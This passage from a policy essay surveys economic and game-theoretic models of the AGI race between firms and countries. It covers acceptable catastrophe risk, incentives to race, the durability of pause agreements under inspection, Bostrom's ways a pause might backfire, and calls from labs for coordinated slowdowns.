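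If the yearly threat is a little above 1.1%, the acceptable transition risk exceeds 10%. That fits the warning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

Binder also noticed that publishing a safety technique can raise the total risk, because people who feel better protected take more chances. For example, suppose an international project has private methods that will let it launch in five years at a 1% risk. A rival government lacks these methods and doesn't trust the project to protect it. The government faces a 20% risk and won't launch for 7.9 years, so the project launches first and the total risk is about 1.5%. If the project now publishes a technique that cuts the government's risk from 20% to 8%, the government launches at once, and the total risk rises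 to 8%.

This happens only if someone more careful would otherwise have launched first, or would have stopped the government from launching. If the government was going to be first anyway, the same technique lowers the total risk from 9.8% to 8%. Binder's point is therefore a weak argument for secrecy in general, but a good reason to consider, before publishing, who is close to launching.

### Racing at a loss

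Companies compete for a prize as well as for survival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

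Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing because staying out doesn't protect them from a catastrophe that a rival causes. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI is worth 10 to the winner if it goes well, every firm loses 15 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. The winner expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, so every firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But a firm expects −7.5 if a rival gets there first, so winning is still better than losing.

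An article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests this explains why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while building it quickly. A rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to cut corners.

In the model, several policies help, but each only under some conditions. Mergers reduce the number of racers. A firm that convincingly commits to going slower can lead others to slow down too, and a cautious public project can have a similar effect. Limits on computing power are less reliable. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it more dangerous only above the critical number of firms. Below that number, they also allow more safety work, so a cap could make AGI more dangerous.

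The case for mergers depends on how the danger works. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The most reckless player determines how far everyone goes, and additional players make the group less reckless, so merging three labs into two would make it more reckless. Firms may also wait too long because each can learn from its rivals' experiments, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026).

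*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs competing in Gan's 18-month takeoff. If they run at full speed, another month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.083. Each lab counts only a third of this, about 0.028, but that is still 11 times what it loses by receiving its payoff a month later, so without a prize for coming first, the labs would slow down a great deal. A common limit on research, chosen for the labs' joint benefit, would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

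Gan assumes a full speed for the labs, then sets the strength of competition so that they choose it. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition must be to produce such a race, but it is not evidence that real competition is that strong. Gan's results are also less encouraging about voluntary restraint than those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, because when one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

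Safety rules without a speed limit don't help much either. Making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the risk only to 54%. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit and no penalties. In Gan's model, a lab under such rules gains as much from speeding up as it would without them.

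### When fear of disaster is enough

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms might slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. Neither firm is in danger as long as safety research can handle the more capable of their AIs. Once it can't, each year brings a chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

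Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms slow to that speed, each gives up 5% a year in profit growth. When racing carries a constant yearly risk of less than 5%, both firms do better by racing, and no permanent slowdown can be sustained. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 10% a year, so above a 10% risk even this firm gains from slowing down briefly, and permanent racing is no longer stable. Between 5% and 10%, the firms might race or cooperate, depending on what each expects the other to do.

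Most people would find a 4% yearly chance of disaster intolerable, but these firms would race until the disaster came, because they count only their own lost profits. Faster safety research would help. If it moved at three-quarters of full speed, both cut-offs would halve, because staying safe would cost the firms less. Binder worried about the opposite effect.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, describing a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The two models seem to differ mainly in how much a firm earns if it falls behind. In the bleaker model, the winner takes almost everything, while in the other, a firm that falls behind still earns money and has something to lose. If governments or companies could guarantee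 the runner-up a decent share, they would weaken the strongest reason to race.

Restraint also depends on how soon rivals see each other's new models. Suppose the yearly risk is 5.5%, and the firms in the earlier example discount future profits at 15% a year and reveal new models only after a lag. A slowdown then holds only if the lag is about a year or less, because a longer lag lets a firm that cheats build too large a lead.

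*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that distrust can be just as damaging, because two firms will both race until disaster if each thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

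### How long can a pause between countries last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines such an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. About 81% of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses alone, the follower has fewer of these ideas left to draw on as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

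| Who pauses | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 80% |
| Leader alone | 12 months | 29% |
| Both | 12 months | 27% |
| Both | 24 months | 7% |
| Both | 36 months | 2.3% |

These figures apply only if the first country to finish its takeoff also ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. If the second country's takeoff instead continues to the end, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Almost all the benefit of that pause therefore depends on the first country's ability to end the danger from the second.

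Joint pauses also get harder to enforce as they go on. Both countries keep adding chips while their models are frozen, so a country that secretly resumes research progresses faster the later it starts. If the follower resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The time available to catch a violation therefore more than halves over two years, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

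To find when this breaks an agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, and the other country then resumes the race, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q. Cheating is no better than cooperating once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Reaching 32% takes more monitoring as the available time shrinks, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. In the example, the cost of monitoring exceeds 1.5 after 18.9 months.

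Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. None of these agreements lasts nearly as long as the five-year pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*, though that plan's threat to destroy newly added chips targets the source of the problem.

The 18.9-month figure is only an illustration, because the payoffs are invented. The result also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's simulation, the leader still finishes the takeoff first even if it waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the first day, so this kind of cheating achieves little if only the finish matters.

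The agreement is more fragile if the countries believe the 80% figure for a race. At first, a leader that caught a rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

A foreign rival can also turn a helpful domestic rule into a harmful one. A ceiling on monthly hazard lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but if the follower keeps racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and both countries have very dangerous systems. By contrast, a fixed rule that puts 5% of the leader's compute into capability research and 25% into safety lowers the global risk to 41%.

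### How a pause can backfire

Cheating is one of 14 ways Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The table groups them by mechanism and adds the timing-model input each group would mainly affect.

| Mechanism | Bostrom's examples | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Development moves into worse hands | Less scrupulous developers continue elsewhere; a national security exemption shifts work to the military; countries cheat or fight over accusations of cheating; the campaign itself intensifies the race | A more dangerous launch |
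| Safety work loses support or focus | A pause comes too early and looks pointless; warnings go unheeded, no disaster follows and the people who gave them lose credibility; box-ticking replaces real safety work; extremism polarises the debate; AI companies close ranks against safety researchers | Slower safety progress |
| The waiting period gets worse | A recession makes people more hostile to one another; dangers from existing AI last longer; enforcement leads towards totalitarian rule | A higher interim hazard, or a worse future |
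| The pause ends badly or never ends | Hardware and algorithms improve during the pause and then cause a sudden leap in AI; a short moratorium becomes permanent | A jump in transition risk, or no launch |

Bostrom calls these outcomes quite plausible but gives no probabilities. They can't all happen, since a pause that nobody adopts won't produce a global police state. Even a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, for example by persuading governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

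The dangers of a pause depend on its form. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some or all of its lead for extra precautions. This requires no new agency, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But nobody clearly led when Bostrom wrote in early 2026, and any lead was a few months. The same approach looks better between countries in Gan's figures, where one country pausing alone for 12 months achieves nearly as much as a joint pause of the same length.

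A national moratorium can last longer, but it increases the risks of bureaucracy, militarisation and a seizure of power by people inside the government. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Allowing development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory, but officials may be unable to write standards that are precise enough.

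An international ban with good verification could close the military loophole. It is also the type of pause most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else, and the system that enforces it could become oppressive. If enforcement were weak, the least cooperative states would be the ones to continue development. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

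### The case for slowing down together

Many of the people building AI want to be able to slow down. In June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's call for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier AI together. In July, Fortune (2026) covered a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They want government help because, as in the racing models, no lab can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that this is so and that a slowdown may soon be necessary. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards. Critics answer that government intervention could mainly protect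 the leading companies.

Another common objection is that China would win. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and fewer advances to steal. Gan's 81% seems to support this, but it isn't independent evidence, because Gan derived it from the organisation's own assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to catch up. Even if the figure is right, it gives the leader only a year.

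In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because it would be too easy to break out of one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this objection and disputes the usual view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement needs penalties. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side prefers to slow down if the other does, and mainly needs to know what the other is doing.

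Several proposals aim to provide that knowledge without requiring trust. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) argues that verification could give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. Gan's 32% suggests that inspections can deter cheating even if they are far from perfect. But at that level, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three, which may be more risk than a government will accept.

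Inspections also can't make a country want an agreement whose terms are bad for it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Gan's game gives some support to the first claim. If the leader would have 55% of strategic control instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9.
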